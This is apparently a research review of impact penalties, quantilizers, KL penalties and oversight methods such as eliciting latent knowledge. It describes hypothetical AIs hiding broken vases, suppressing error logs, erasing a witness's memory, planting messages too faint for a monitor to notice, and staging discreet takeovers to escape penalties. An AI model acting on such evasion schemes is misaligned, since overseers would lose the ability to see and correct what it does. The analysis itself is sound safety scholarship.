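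The commenter proposed starting the slice an hour after the AI started, which would leave the AI less time to act unchecked. Armstrong had chosen 50 years so that every trace of the room's contents would have time to fade. An earlier slice would need a more destructive ending, like the antimatter bomb in his previous design, and he wanted to avoid that.

His reply makes a 49-year rampage look very unlikely to succeed, but it is much weaker against small-scale harm. An AI that spent an afternoon misusing one laboratory would have far less to restore, and very little of the evidence would have escaped into space.

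### Effects beyond the slice

The AI might also leave the slice looking normal but arrange for something to happen afterwards. The same commenter suggested that it could bias the future in ways that *P* wouldn't detect, perhaps by changing the chance that people later develop another AI. Someone else proposed that it could leave a much later AI a message too faint for *P* to detect.

Any effect the AI has on year 60 has to pass through the slice at year 50. If *P* could read the slice exactly, an AI that shifted the probabilities for year 60 would have to shift those for year 50 by at least as much, which *P* could see. But *P*'s readings are noisy, while the particles themselves are not, so the AI could in principle encode a message in differences smaller than the noise.

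The commenter suggested adding a second slice at 60 years, and Armstrong suggested a single thick slice covering the whole decade. The commenter thought it highly unlikely that the AI's influence could then stay below the noise for ten years and still have a large effect later. They would have liked a slice that extended for ever, but uncertainty about the distant future would make that virtually impossible, so they proposed letting the required certainty fade with time.

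Armstrong accepted that the hidden message was a problem, but noted that the plan needs a dangerous later AI to receive the message, and that such an AI would be very bad in any case. This makes the plan less likely to work, but it doesn't remove the first AI's reason to try. If the message doesn't measurably affect the penalty, even a small chance that somebody will find it is enough reason to leave it.

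### Harm that leaves no record

*P* can tell whether the AI changed the state of the world in 50 years' time, but people also care about what happens before then. For example, nineteenth-century Londoners could be very cruel to others even when neither they nor their victims left a trace.

Armstrong mentions that an AI limited in this way could undetectably make people's deaths more pleasant. It could therefore also make them more painful. A commenter added that the AI could simulate humans without restriction. If simulated people can suffer, they could suffer inside the AI's computer for the whole hour before the designers overwrote it. Armstrong answered several of the commenter's other points but not this one.

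Commenters on *Impact Measure Desiderata*, a blog post about what a good impact measure should do, discussed a related worry. Causing extreme suffering might involve less physical change than the AI's ordinary work, so extortion could be the lowest-impact way to achieve some goal. One commenter answered that the AI couldn't keep the extortion secret from its victims, so it would incur a penalty. Another replied that the AI could extort a different group and force them to keep quiet. Enforced silence would do little to hide the extortion from *P*, which can examine the particles in the victims' brains, but it might work if all the victims had died long before the slice and their bodies had decayed.

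A stronger observer or a thicker slice wouldn't solve this. The method lets an AI make a paperclip only because small events in a closed room eventually become impossible to recover, and that includes small acts of cruelty. The test is much better at preventing large, lasting harm, since the deaths of millions of people would still be obvious after 50 years.

### The incentive to hide

An AI with this penalty has a reason to conceal what it does. Commenters noticed this even with Armstrong's earlier design, in which a disciple AI makes a paperclip in a box before a bomb destroys the contents. One commenter on *Domesticating reduced impact AIs* expected the disciple to wreck or subvert any sensors that might reveal the paperclip, or to wait until a few seconds before the explosion and then frantically make one. The commenter thought this was a fairly innocuous failure.

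Another commenter described a more dangerous case. News that the AI had made a paperclip could affect the future, so the AI might make it and then carefully take over the universe to ensure that nobody ever found out. Armstrong replied that the AI would have to keep the takeover out of its own estimate of the difference. It could distinguish either a discreet or a blatant takeover from doing nothing with equal confidence, so it would expect the same large penalty for both. The commenter answered that the AI might know that the two worlds differed and still accept the penalty, if the difference was small under the formula. A third participant pointed out that even if a discreet takeover had a lower penalty than a blatant one, just making the paperclip should have a far lower penalty than either.

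Armstrong's reply is a good one if the formula uses the likelihood ratio for the whole slice, because a discreet takeover that *P* could still detect with near certainty would have an enormous expected ratio. The commenter has a stronger case under the sampled version. A discreet takeover leaves evidence in fewer places, so *P* needs more data to find it, which lowers the AI's penalty.

The AI might try to mislead *P* instead of erasing the evidence. A commenter on *Reduced impact AI* suggested that it could plant something in the slice to attack *P* or convince it that another project's AI was responsible. Armstrong answered that *P* is a theoretical construction with no physical parts to attack, though he agreed that the general worry about hacking was worth thinking about. The likelihood ratio also penalises a false story unless the events in it were already likely. If another project's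 AI had a 1% chance of taking over anyway, an AI that was certain to stage such a takeover would produce a ratio of 1/0.01, or 100.

A commenter on *The mathematics of reduced impact* objected more generally that a large penalty gives the AI a reason to use a great deal of power. It might deploy nanotechnology on a massive scale to cancel every small effect of its own existence. Someone replied that the AI can always do nothing, and that with a bounded task score, the designers only need a measure that reliably penalises massive nanotechnology by more than the AI can gain from the task.

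This reply assumes that doing nothing leaves no trace, which may stop being true while the AI is running. Suppose a cleaner opens the wrong door and sees the AI at work. If she remembers it, the expected ratio is 25 even if the AI does nothing more. If the AI can make her forget without leaving other evidence, the ratio falls to about 1. With μ at 1, tampering with her memory gains the AI 24 points, while the whole task is worth only one point. Arbital describes a similar incentive for an AI with an impact penalty to edit its programmers so that they do whatever they would have done if it had taken no action.

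The penalty also discourages the AI from letting its designers learn anything. If they run it as an experiment and change their plans because of the result, those changes are evidence that it ran. Armstrong avoids this by exempting a single output channel from the test. The AI may then affect the future through its answer but still has a reason to conceal everything else.

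## Limits that rest on what human overseers see

Designers can get a cruder but more practical limit by replacing the ideal observer with a person. This overseer watches the agent through a camera or reads its logs, and penalises it for any damage. Because the overseer can recognise a broken vase on sight, designers don't have to list billions of variables or define a world in which the agent never ran.

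However, the overseer can only penalise damage they can see. Suppose the robot again earns 1 point for the shortcut that breaks the vase and 0.95 for the detour. Afterwards, an overseer looks at the room through a camera and deducts 0.5 points if they see a broken vase. The robot could also take the shortcut and leave the pieces out of the camera's view, which takes a little time and lowers its task reward to 0.98.

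| Action | What happens to the vase | What the overseer sees | Task reward | Deduction | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | Intact | Vase in place | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Detour | Intact | Vase in place | 0.95 | 0 | 0.95 |
| Shortcut, pieces in view | Broken | Broken vase | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Shortcut, pieces out of view | Broken | No vase | 0.98 | 0 | 0.98 |

The deduction makes the detour better than breaking the vase openly, as the designers intended, but it makes breaking the vase and hiding the pieces better still. Raising the deduction to 50 points changes nothing, because it never applies to the hidden breakage. With no deduction, the robot would have left the pieces on the floor, where someone would have found them and corrected its goal.

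An overseer who penalises suspected damage does better. If the overseer sees an empty shelf and deducts 0.5 points times the probability that the vase is broken, the robot prefers the detour once that probability exceeds 6%. But the robot also loses points when someone has only borrowed the vase, so it gains by stopping people from borrowing things or by spending its time proving that it did no harm.

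### Looking better than the truth

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out when this happens in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way of training language models. People compare pairs of an AI system's behaviours, developers fit a scoring function to their choices, and the system learns to score highly on it. Earlier proofs about RLHF assumed that people saw everything the system did. In those proofs, the probability that a person prefers behaviour A to behaviour B is

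1 / (1 + e^(−β(*G*(A) − *G*(B)))),

where *G* is the true total reward and β sets how reliably the person picks the better one. With unlimited comparisons, these probabilities reveal every difference in *G*, which is enough to find the best behaviour.

In the 2024 analysis, the person sees only observations, forms a belief about what happened, and chooses according to the expected reward under that belief. Training that ignores this produces a system that maximises how good its behaviour looks. Let *J* be a policy's true expected reward and *J*ₒ the reward it appears to earn. If *E*⁺ is the average amount by which the person overestimates the reward, and *E*⁻ the average amount by which they underestimate it, then

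*J*ₒ = *J* + *E*⁺ − *E*⁻.

Lang and colleagues defined two failures by comparing a policy with a reference policy. In deceptive inflation, the policy has a higher *E*⁺ and a higher *J*ₒ than the reference. In overjustification, it has a lower *E*⁻ but also a lower *J*, because it gives up real value to make a good impression.

*When Your AIs Deceive You* proves that a trained policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both under certain conditions. Each state must always produce the same observation. The reference policy must maximise the true expected return, *J*, but not *J*ₒ, the expected return as overseers judge it from their observations. The trained policy must maximise *J*ₒ but not *J*. It then has a lower *J* and a higher *J*ₒ than the reference policy. Since *J*ₒ − *J* equals *E*⁺ − *E*⁻, the overseers' average overestimation minus their average underestimation,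 that difference must be higher too. Either *E*⁺ is higher, which is deceptive inflation, or *E*⁻ is lower, which is overjustification, or both.

One of their examples is an assistant that installs software and can hide error messages from the user. Suppose a successful installation is worth 6 points, a failure the user can see −5, a hidden failure −6, and not trying 0. The installation works half the time, so trying openly is worth 0.5 points on average and trying with errors hidden is worth 0. An empty log could mean either a hidden failure or that the assistant never tried. If the overseer considers these equally likely, an empty log looks worth −3. Trying with errors hidden then appears to be worth 1.5 points on average, three times as much as trying openly. The assistant would stop hiding errors only if the overseer gave a hidden failure a probability above 83%.

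The opposite mistake leads to overjustification. If a successful installation normally produces no message, and the overseer tends to take silence to mean that the assistant skipped the job, the assistant learns to produce long logs that the overseer doesn't want. The paper compares this with a PhD student who spends a whole weekly meeting reviewing last week's work, leaving no time to discuss what to do next.

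Neither failure would occur if the overseer knew the agent's exact policy and reasoned perfectly about its results. *J*ₒ would then equal *J*, even if the overseer saw nothing. Lang and colleagues call this case unrealistic. Their analysis also leaves out a problem that has since become more pressing, that an AI system may itself tell people how its work went. They imagine a system that manages someone's savings and reports growth while the savings shrink. *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (2026) takes up their analysis for AI agents that work through many steps and whose evaluators may lack time to check the whole record.

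### Modelling what the overseer believes

If designers know how an overseer forms beliefs, they can try to correct for the overseer's limited view. Suppose an overseer gives −10 to a room with pieces of vase on the floor and −5 to a room with an empty shelf. A robot trained on these scores without correction would learn that hiding a breakage halves the penalty.

Suppose the designers also know that an overseer who sees an empty shelf thinks the vase is equally likely to have been broken or moved. The score of −5 is then the average of −10 for a broken vase and an unknown score *m* for a moved one. Solving −5 = ½ × (−10) + ½*m* gives *m* = 0. Moving the vase therefore scores 0 and breaking it scores −10, whether or not the overseer can see the pieces. The training program can apply the −10 to a hidden breakage as long as its own data include the breakage.

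The correction fails if the overseer never sees any pieces. The feedback then gives only one equation, −5 = ½*b* + ½*m*, where *b* is the value of a broken vase. The correct answer, *b* = −10 and *m* = 0, fits the feedback, but so does *b* = 0 and *m* = −10. A robot trained on the wrong answer would prefer breaking the vase to moving it. More feedback of the same kind wouldn't help, because both answers predict the same scores.

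Lang and colleagues call this leftover freedom "ambiguity". In their software example, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant had arranged to hide errors. The feedback therefore fixes only the average value of these two kinds of success, weighted by how likely the overseer thinks each one is. A scoring function can fit the feedback perfectly while giving an enormous reward for succeeding after arranging to hide errors, provided it gives a low enough reward for succeeding without doing so.

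The researchers tested the correction in four tiny simulations with an artificial overseer whose beliefs they knew. Standard training never produced the best policy. Training that accounted for the overseer's beliefs produced it in three of the four. The researchers attributed one of those successes to luck, because their theory predicted that some ambiguity would remain in that simulation. They also proved that when there is no ambiguity, a small mistake about the overseer's beliefs leads to only a small mistake in the inferred rewards.

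*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) develops this into a method with two models. One describes the agent's actual behaviour in terms of features that people care about, such as a broken vase. The other describes which of these features the overseer believes are present. Standard RLHF in effect uses the first model for both, as if the overseer always knew what happened, so the reward it learns measures how good the behaviour looks to the overseer.

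A belief model is complete if the overseer's feedback leaves only one possible scoring of the agent's actual behaviour. When the total score is a weighted sum of features, this requires every actual combination of features to be a weighted combination of the overseer's beliefs about those features. Write (1, 0) for a broken vase and (0, 1) for a moved one. An overseer who sometimes sees pieces and sometimes sees only empty shelves believes (1, 0) in the first case and (½, ½) in the second. Twice the second belief minus the first gives (0, 1), so the model is complete. An overseer who only ever sees empty shelves has the single belief (½, ½), and no multiple of it gives (1, 0) or (0, 1). The model can be complete even if the overseer misjudges empty shelves every time, provided the designers know how the misjudgement works.

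Designers cannot write down a real person's beliefs exactly, so the 2025 paper lets them use a richer model that "covers" the true one. A model covers the true one if a single translation converts its account of events into the features people care about and its account of the overseer's beliefs into the overseer's actual beliefs. If the richer model is also complete, the feedback still determines the correct scores.

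The paper suggests getting such a model from the internal representations of a large AI model adapted to mimic the overseer, but doesn't test the idea. Its most doubtful assumption seems to be that a network that knows far more than the overseer would faithfully reproduce the overseer's mistakes, and represent them in the same way it represents the truth.

### Asking the system what it knows

A system that can predict what a camera will show must often work out what is happening out of shot. Designers could try to get the system to report this, instead of modelling the overseer's mistakes. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) named the problem of training a system to do so and illustrated it with the SmartVault, a building where an AI guards a diamond.

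The AI contains a predictor that forecasts what the camera will show for a given sequence of actions. People rate the forecast videos, and the AI searches for action sequences whose videos they will rate highly. Many of these sequences are too complicated for people to follow. Such a sequence might swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera, and the video would look as good as if the diamond were safe. As the thieves become more skilled, the diamond gets harder to protect, but the video may be no harder to fake.

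Extra cameras would help, but Christiano and colleagues don't want safety to depend on adding sensors faster than the AI can find ways round them. They would add a "reporter", a part of the system trained to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. People can label the answers in easy cases, where they are sure what happened, and hope the reporter is equally honest in hard ones.

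Two different kinds of reporter would pass this training. A direct translator states in human terms what the predictor has inferred about the room. A human simulator answers with what a person would conclude from the video.

| What happens | Used in training? | Direct translator's answer | Human simulator's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays in place | Yes | Still there | Still there |
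| A thief carries it off in plain view | Yes | Gone | Gone |
| A perfect fake replaces it | No | Gone | Still there |

Neither reporter makes errors in training, so the designers can't tell from the training results which one they have. If the people who label the data make a mistake, the human simulator scores better, because it copies the mistake. An AI with a human simulator as its reporter has the same incentive to fool people as an AI with no reporter.

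Designers might reward reporters whose answers depend closely on the predictor's internal state, since a human simulator needs only the video and the list of actions. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* gives a counterexample. A reporter could use the internal state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the many situations a person would consider possible given the video, so its answers would depend on the internal state without describing it.

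In 2021 Christiano and colleagues hoped for significant progress within a year, but Lang and colleagues still described the problem as unsolved in 2024. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves that no training strategy can solve it without favouring some robustly capable agents over others. The direct translator and the human simulator can belong to equally capable systems, so training must use something besides good performance to select the direct translator, which is the honest one.

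Experiments give more grounds for optimism, though in easier settings. *Split Personality Training* (2026) reviews work in which simple formulas fitted to a language model's internal activity recovered correct answers even when the model's output was wrong. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues trained models to use a particular fact, such as the user's sex, while denying that they knew it. Another language model, the auditor, then tried to discover the fact. Many of the techniques they gave the auditor beat simple baselines, and the most effective ones didn't need access to the model's internals. But the researchers had planted the facts and could check every guess, whereas nobody can check whether the reporter in the SmartVault is right about a perfect fake.

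In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) had a model judge whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition problem was correct. During training, the model could earn reward for agreeing with wrong answers, and each prompt described how suggestible its evaluator was. The researchers then tested the model with a description of a strict evaluator, a kind it had not seen in training. It accepted 21.6% of wrong answers on average, compared with 47.9% for a model trained without the descriptions. The method worked well in six of nine runs and failed in the other three. Because humans can easily check one-digit addition, the experiment gives little evidence about facts that no evaluator could have checked.

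### Siren worlds

Armstrong's blog post *Siren worlds and the perils of over-optimised search* describes how choosing by appearances goes wrong even when the AI is honest about its plans. In its example, an evil AI must design possible future worlds and show them to human inspectors. If they approve a world, the AI carries out the plan exactly. It can do harm only through its choice of worlds, so it designs one that looks irresistible to the inspectors and puts immense suffering in places they won't look. Armstrong calls this a siren world, and it is possible because a whole future is vastly more complicated than any inspection of it.

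If siren worlds are possible, anyone who searches through all possible worlds for the one that looks best may find one, even without an evil AI. Armstrong expects such a search to turn up "marketing worlds" more often. These contain no deliberate evil, but everything in them serves to impress the inspector. In a comment, he compares a population of happy people who live as they please with one of puppets that can display any feeling on command. The puppets' owner can make them score higher on any scale of visible happiness.

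One commenter objected that nobody can search through whole universes. Someone replied that people might ask an AI to simulate the results of its plan, glance at them and approve, which is roughly how the SmartVault works. An agent that minimises the damage an overseer sees does a similar search, picking the plan that looks most harmless out of all those that finish its task. More thorough inspection changes which plan it picks and makes some deceptions too difficult, but the agent still selects for whatever passes the inspection.

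Armstrong attributes the problem to searching too intensely. Suppose a million worlds would look acceptable to an inspector, and 100 of them are marketing worlds. Picking an acceptable world at random gives a marketing world one time in 10,000, while picking the most impressive one gives a marketing world almost every time. He therefore suggests choosing at random among acceptable worlds, and mentions a commenter's idea of taking the first acceptable one found.

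Searching fewer worlds also helps. The best-looking of 1,000 random worlds is very unlikely to be a marketing world, but it is also unlikely to be good, and Armstrong guesses that finding good worlds would mean searching at least a trillion. He suggests restricting the search to realistic choices instead. Twenty-five yes-or-no decisions that matter to humanity's future would give about 33 million worlds, few enough that a marketing world probably wouldn't be among them. This works only if none of the decisions involves switching on another AI that is trying to impress the inspectors. Designers could also limit the candidates to what a trusted person would do, which would exclude most of the strange plans that score highest on appearances.

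## Staying close to a safe default way of acting

Designers can judge a plan by how likely a trusted person would be to choose it, rather than by what it does to the world. They first choose a default policy, a way of acting that they consider safe, such as typing at random or doing what a human would do. The agent may choose some actions more often than the default policy does, but only up to a limit. This method doesn't require a baseline, a measure of change or an observer.

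### Ignoring instrumental value

If seizing a steelworks would help with almost any goal, people who don't know a powerful agent's goal can still predict that it will try to seize one. The blog post *Instrumental ignoring AI, Dumb but not useless* describes an agent that must prevent such predictions by acting so that someone who doesn't know its goal can predict its actions no better than they could predict those of the default policy. The post calls the design unworkable because it needs infinite computing power, but the rule is simple enough to analyse.

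Let *g*(*u*) be the prior probability of goal *u*, *h*(*a*) the probability that the default policy takes action *a*, and *f*(*a*|*u*) the probability that an agent with goal *u* takes it. For every action, the agent must satisfy

Σ *g*(*u*)*f*(*a*|*u*) = *h*(*a*),

where the sum runs over all goals. The left side is the probability that someone ignorant of the goal would give to the action. Among all the ways of meeting this condition, the agent uses the one with the highest expected utility, averaged over the goals.

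No term in the sum can be negative, so no single term can exceed the total. Therefore *g*(*u*)*f*(*a*|*u*) ≤ *h*(*a*), and dividing by *g*(*u*) gives

*f*(*a*|*u*) ≤ *h*(*a*)/*g*(*u*).

If a goal has a prior probability of 1/1,000 and the default policy would carry out a plan one time in a billion, an agent with that goal will carry it out at most one time in a million. This cap doesn't depend on how clever the agent is or how much the plan would help it.

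The post gives a slightly different argument for the design's safety. If the designers drew a goal at random from *g*, the agent would behave exactly like the default policy, so they only have to choose a goal that is better than a random one.

### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed a better-known limit of this kind, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises. A quantilizer ranks the default policy's possible actions by expected utility, keeps the best fraction *q* of them, and picks one of these at random. The fraction is measured by probability under the default policy, so common actions take up more of it than rare ones. With *q* at 0.01, the agent picks from the best 1% of what the default policy would do.

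Keeping a fraction *q* of the probability and scaling it up to 1 multiplies the chance of each action by at most 1/*q*. The cap is therefore *h*(*a*)/*q*, as before but with *q* in place of *g*(*u*). This cap also limits harms that nobody has listed. If no action can have a negative cost, a quantilizer's expected cost is at most 10 times that of the default policy when *q* = 0.1, and at most 100 times when *q* = 0.01.

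Taylor also proved that no other method with the same guarantee achieves more expected utility. If an agent may give each action a probability of at most *h*(*a*)/*q*, it does best by giving that much to the action with the highest expected utility, then to the next highest, and so on until the probabilities add up to 1, which is what quantilization does.

### When one plan serves every goal

The two caps look alike, but the ignoring rule is stricter about plans that help with many goals. Suppose an agent is equally likely to want paperclips or staples. By default, it makes a paperclip 49.5% of the time, makes a staple 49.5% of the time and seizes a steelworks 1% of the time. Seizing the steelworks is the best action for both goals. The table compares the ignoring design with a quantilizer whose *q* is ½, so both caps are twice the default probability.

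| Agent's goal | Action | Ignoring design | Quantilizer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paperclips | Make a paperclip | 99% | 98% |
| Paperclips | Seize the steelworks | 1% | 2% |
| Staples | Make a staple | 99% | 98% |
| Staples | Seize the steelworks | 1% | 2% |

The quantilizer doubles the chance of a seizure whichever goal it has. Under the ignoring rule, the chance must still average 1% over both goals, so it can rise under one goal only if it falls under the other. If there are 1,000 equally likely goals and the default policy carries out a plan one time in a billion, a quantilizer with *q* = 1/1,000 could carry out that plan one time in a million for every goal. The ignoring agent would still carry it out one time in a billion, averaged over the goals.

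However, the goals need not get equal shares of the allowance. If the designers score each paperclip at 100 points and each staple at one, the ignoring agent gains more on average by giving the whole allowance to paperclips, so the paperclip agent seizes the steelworks 2% of the time and the staple agent never does. A commenter on the post noted that doubling a utility function leaves its meaning unchanged but can change the agent's behaviour, and that any choice of common scale has the same problem. The commenter suggested treating the choice of *f* as a bargain between the goals, which would first require a satisfactory theory of bargaining.

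### Repeated use

Both limits weaken if the agent makes many choices. In the blog post's example, an AI can output only 0 or 1, each with a default probability of ½, and its goal is either paperclips or staples. The paperclip AI can always output the digit it prefers as long as the staple AI outputs the other one. Each choice satisfies the rule, but after millions of choices the paperclip AI may have written the complete code of an unrestricted paperclip maximiser, while the staple AI would have written the same code with every digit reversed.

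A quantilizer's multipliers compound when it acts repeatedly. If it uses *q* = 0.1 afresh each day, a ten-day sequence of actions can become 10¹⁰ times as likely as under the default policy, so a dangerous sequence with a default probability of one in a trillion could have a 1% chance. MIRI lists poor behaviour in repeated games among the weaknesses Taylor found.

A commenter on the ignoring design proposed applying the rule to whole policies instead of single actions. The million digits of code would then count as one choice, with a default probability of ½ to the millionth power, which the rule would at most double. A quantilizer can also choose once among ten-day plans, which keeps the multiplier at 10. But a plan drawn from the best tenth will be only slightly better than the default on most days. The number of possible plans also grows exponentially with their length, which makes ranking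 them much harder.

### A dangerous default

Both rules multiply the risk already in the default policy. If people in the agent's position would cause a disaster one time in 1,000, a quantilizer with *q* = 1/1,000 may cause it every time. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilization to picking at random from a large heap of apples that contains one rotten one, and raises the question of where designers would get a distribution they could trust like this.

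They also have to choose *q*. Carey's *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?* (2019) divides an action's true value into a visible score, which the agent knows, and a hidden part. If the hidden part is never positive and the default policy loses *k* points to it on average, a quantilizer's true value is at least its visible score minus *k*/*q*. The table illustrates this with *k* = 0.1 and invented scores.

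| *q* | Average visible score | Largest possible hidden loss | Guaranteed true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (pure imitation) | 5 | 0.1 | 4.9 |
| 0.1 | 8 | 1 | 7 |
| 0.01 | 9 | 10 | −1 |

Lowering *q* raises the visible score in every row, so designers who watched only that score would choose 0.01. *Embedded Agency* warns that lowering *q* seems to improve performance until the agent fails, possibly without warning. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) analyses a quantilizing agent whose threshold is set in advance, but leaves open how an agent could adjust the threshold itself.

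For the guarantee to hold, the hidden part must also have an upper limit. If half of a person's ordinary actions eventually do 1,000 points of hidden good and the other half do 1,000 points of hidden harm, the two cancel out on average. But a quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 might choose only from the harmful half and do 1,000 points of harm every time, without the good that usually offsets it.

Carey compared quantilizers with learning agents that maximised their scores, using three games with deliberately faulty scoring. In one, a car had to reach a finish line but scored points for being further to the right, and the maximiser parked on the right-hand hill. In another, a hopping robot had to move forward but scored points for leaning forward, and the maximiser fell over. In the third, a pinball game, the maximiser trapped the ball between two bumpers, which earned points indefinitely. The quantilizers,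 which learned by imitating the best-scoring human games, did better than the maximisers in all three.

Quantilizers compared less well with plain imitation of all the human games. They clearly beat it only with the hopping robot, at *q* = 0.01, and did somewhat worse in the other two games, including pinball, the only game in which the theory offered a guarantee. The results support imitating people over maximising a faulty score, but give little evidence that the extra selection that distinguishes a quantilizer from an imitator helps.

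A quantilizer might also build a maximiser to do its work. MIRI answers that if the default policy makes such delegation very unlikely, the cap keeps it unlikely. *Embedded Agency* objects that a quantilizer has no special reason to preserve quantilization when it improves itself or builds new agents. MIRI's answer is sound if the default is based on people who would almost never build such a machine, but it is weak if they are software engineers who build AI agents every week.

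### Does the agent still do anything useful?

A commenter said the ignoring design might be a "sponge", a proposal that is safe only because the system does nothing useful. The comment linked to the essay *AGI Ruin*, which argues that humanity can't simply retreat to solving safe, weak problems.

Someone replied that the agent still does some optimising, but no more than the designers did in choosing its goal. Picking one goal out of 1,000 equally likely ones takes about ten bits of information, which is enough to pick one plan out of about 1,000. The agent could therefore help people choose between two plans. The original commenter agreed.

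A stricter form of the charge is harder to answer, because the cap applies equally to good plans and bad ones. If the default policy would find a cure for a cancer one time in a billion, an agent with a multiplier of 1,000 will find it at most one time in a million. Designers can get more from the same multiplier only by making useful actions more common in the default. The blog post suggests having the agent's output call ready-made functions for walking and picking up objects, instead of controlling a robot's motors directly. A robot acting at random would then wander about and pick things up rather than thrash on the floor. Taylor's suggestion of human-like actions would make useful actions much more common still, but it would also bring in human-like mistakes. LessWrong's *Quantilization* describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design.

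### Penalties for diverging from a trusted policy

Developers of language models use a softer limit. In RLHF, they usually subtract a penalty from the reward as the model's behaviour moves away from that of the original model, which had only learned to predict text. The usual score is

expected reward − β × *D*(π ‖ π₀),

where π is the new policy, π₀ is the original one, β is the penalty weight and *D* is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, here applied to the agent's choices instead of to future worlds. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat.

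Korbak and Perez (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, show that without the KL penalty, the model ends up repeating whatever earns the most reward. With the penalty, the best policy multiplies the original probability of each text by *e* raised to the power reward/β, then rescales the results to sum to 1. They interpret this as Bayesian updating, with the original model as the prior and the reward as evidence. If β is 0.5, one extra point of reward makes a text about 7.4 times as likely relative to the others, and 20 extra points make it about 10¹⁷ times as likely.

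A quantilizer caps how many times more likely each action can become than under the default, whereas the KL penalty only limits an average. With a budget of 10 nats, an agent can make certain a plan that originally had a one in 22,000 chance, or give a 1% chance to a plan whose original probability was less than one in 10⁴³⁶.

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved that a penalty on KL divergence from the original model can be useless if the reward has a heavy tail, meaning that the probability of high rewards falls only slowly as the rewards increase. Suppose the original model has a 1/*t*³ chance of getting a reward above *t*. It then gets a reward above a million with probability 10⁻¹⁸. An agent that raises this probability to one in 100,000 gains at least 10 points on average and diverges by only about 0.0003 nats. If it aims for rewards above a billion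 instead, it can gain 10 points with a divergence of about 0.0000004 nats. By aiming for still higher rewards, the agent can reach any average reward while staying as close to the original model as the designers like.

If these enormous rewards are all errors, the agent's reward can grow without limit while its true usefulness stays at the original level. The same strategy fails when the reward has a light tail. If the chance of a reward above *t* is *e*⁻ᵗ, gaining 10 points on average by aiming above a million requires about 10 nats of divergence from the default. Kwa and colleagues proved that weakening the penalty can raise the true value indefinitely when the error and the true value are independent, both have light tails, and the true value has no upper limit.

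Kwa and colleagues then examined two reward models, the scoring functions that developers use in RLHF. The scores of thousands of random or model-generated texts mostly looked light-tailed, although one set was ambiguous. A search for high-scoring strings of text also found nothing worth exploiting. Using the best string 1% of the time would have added about 13 nats of KL divergence and raised the average reward by only 0.026. These results are some evidence against heavy tails in those two models, but the search covered very few of the possible texts. Kwa and colleagues also doubt that errors are independent of true value in practice, and conclude that the KL penalty alone can't explain why RLHF has worked.

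Capping every reward, as Armstrong and Levinstein do with their bounded *u*, removes the heavy tail, but capping only the average reward doesn't, because the agent can reach the cap through rare, enormous errors and then reduce its divergence from the default almost to zero. A cap can also distort the goal. For example, a stock-trading agent with capped rewards would have no reason to prefer a large loss to a ruinous one.

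### Imitators in unfamiliar situations

Heavy tails are a fault in the reward, but the trusted policy can also be faulty. Designers rarely have a perfect description of how a trusted person would act, so they use a model trained to imitate people. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) showed why an agent that stays close to this model may not stay close to the person.

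Suppose a person would never delete the backups, but a model that imitates the person is uncertain about this and gives deletion a 0.1% probability. An agent that also deletes the backups 0.1% of the time has zero divergence from the imitator but infinite divergence from the person.

The problem is worst in new situations. Cohen and colleagues consider an ideal imitator that weighs every computer program that might describe the person's behaviour, with shorter programs starting at higher weights. For each program, a slightly longer one behaves identically until some event happens for the first time, then switches to maximising reward. Both programs make the same predictions until the event happens, so training data from before then cannot change their relative weight. If the switch takes 20 extra bits of code, the imitator gives such programs roughly a millionth of its total weight. The agent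 can wait for the event and then permanently adopt the reward-seeking behaviour, for a one-off penalty of about 20 bits, or 14 nats.

As training data grows, the simplest event that hasn't happened yet becomes more complex, so the code for the switch gets longer. But Cohen and colleagues proved that this complexity grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this to self-driving cars, which keep encountering new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

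An experiment tested part of the argument with an agent trained to play a teacher in a written conversation. The language model Mixtral played the student and also served as the imitator. The agent earned more reward when the student's replies sounded positive, but its total KL divergence from the imitator was limited over the whole conversation. With a limit of 20 nats, the agent used much of this allowance early on to switch to saying nothing. The student then said nothing either, and each empty reply earned a neutral score of 0.5. With a limit of 10 nats, the agent did the same less consistently.

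GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, compared the conversations and rated the original Mixtral teacher above the 20-nat agent 88.7% of the time and above the 10-nat agent 84.7%. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations contains a teacher who keeps silent like this, so the 10-nat agent had probably moved more than 10 nats away from human behaviour. In longer conversations, the 10-nat agent was silent about as often as in shorter ones and the 20-nat agent more often, although the budget per word was smaller. Developers should therefore watch the total divergence. A silent teacher is not a catastrophe, however, and the theory also assumes that the highest-reward plans are generally simple, which the experiment didn't test.

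Total variation distance would be a worse limit than KL divergence. If the designers allowed a distance of 0.01, the agent could seize a steelworks one time in 100, even if the reference policy were a perfect model of a person who would never do it. A finite KL budget at least rules out anything the reference policy never does. Cohen and colleagues proved that under a total variation limit, the only actions that become more likely are those with the highest expected reward.

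One proposal is to use a pessimistic imitator instead. It keeps a set of plausible models of the person and gives each action the lowest probability that any model gives it. If three models put the chance of deleting the backups at 2%, 0.1% and 0, the imitator uses 0. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and the agent asks a human for help with the remaining probability. As long as the correct model is in the set, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the person would. An agent within 10 nats of the imitator is therefore also within 10 nats of the person.

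Requests for help become rare over time, because the cubes of their probabilities have a finite sum. But nobody knew how to compute such an imitator efficiently, so Cohen and colleagues couldn't test it. They were reluctant to recommend a few trained models as a substitute where a mistake could be catastrophic, because all of the models might overlook the same possibility.

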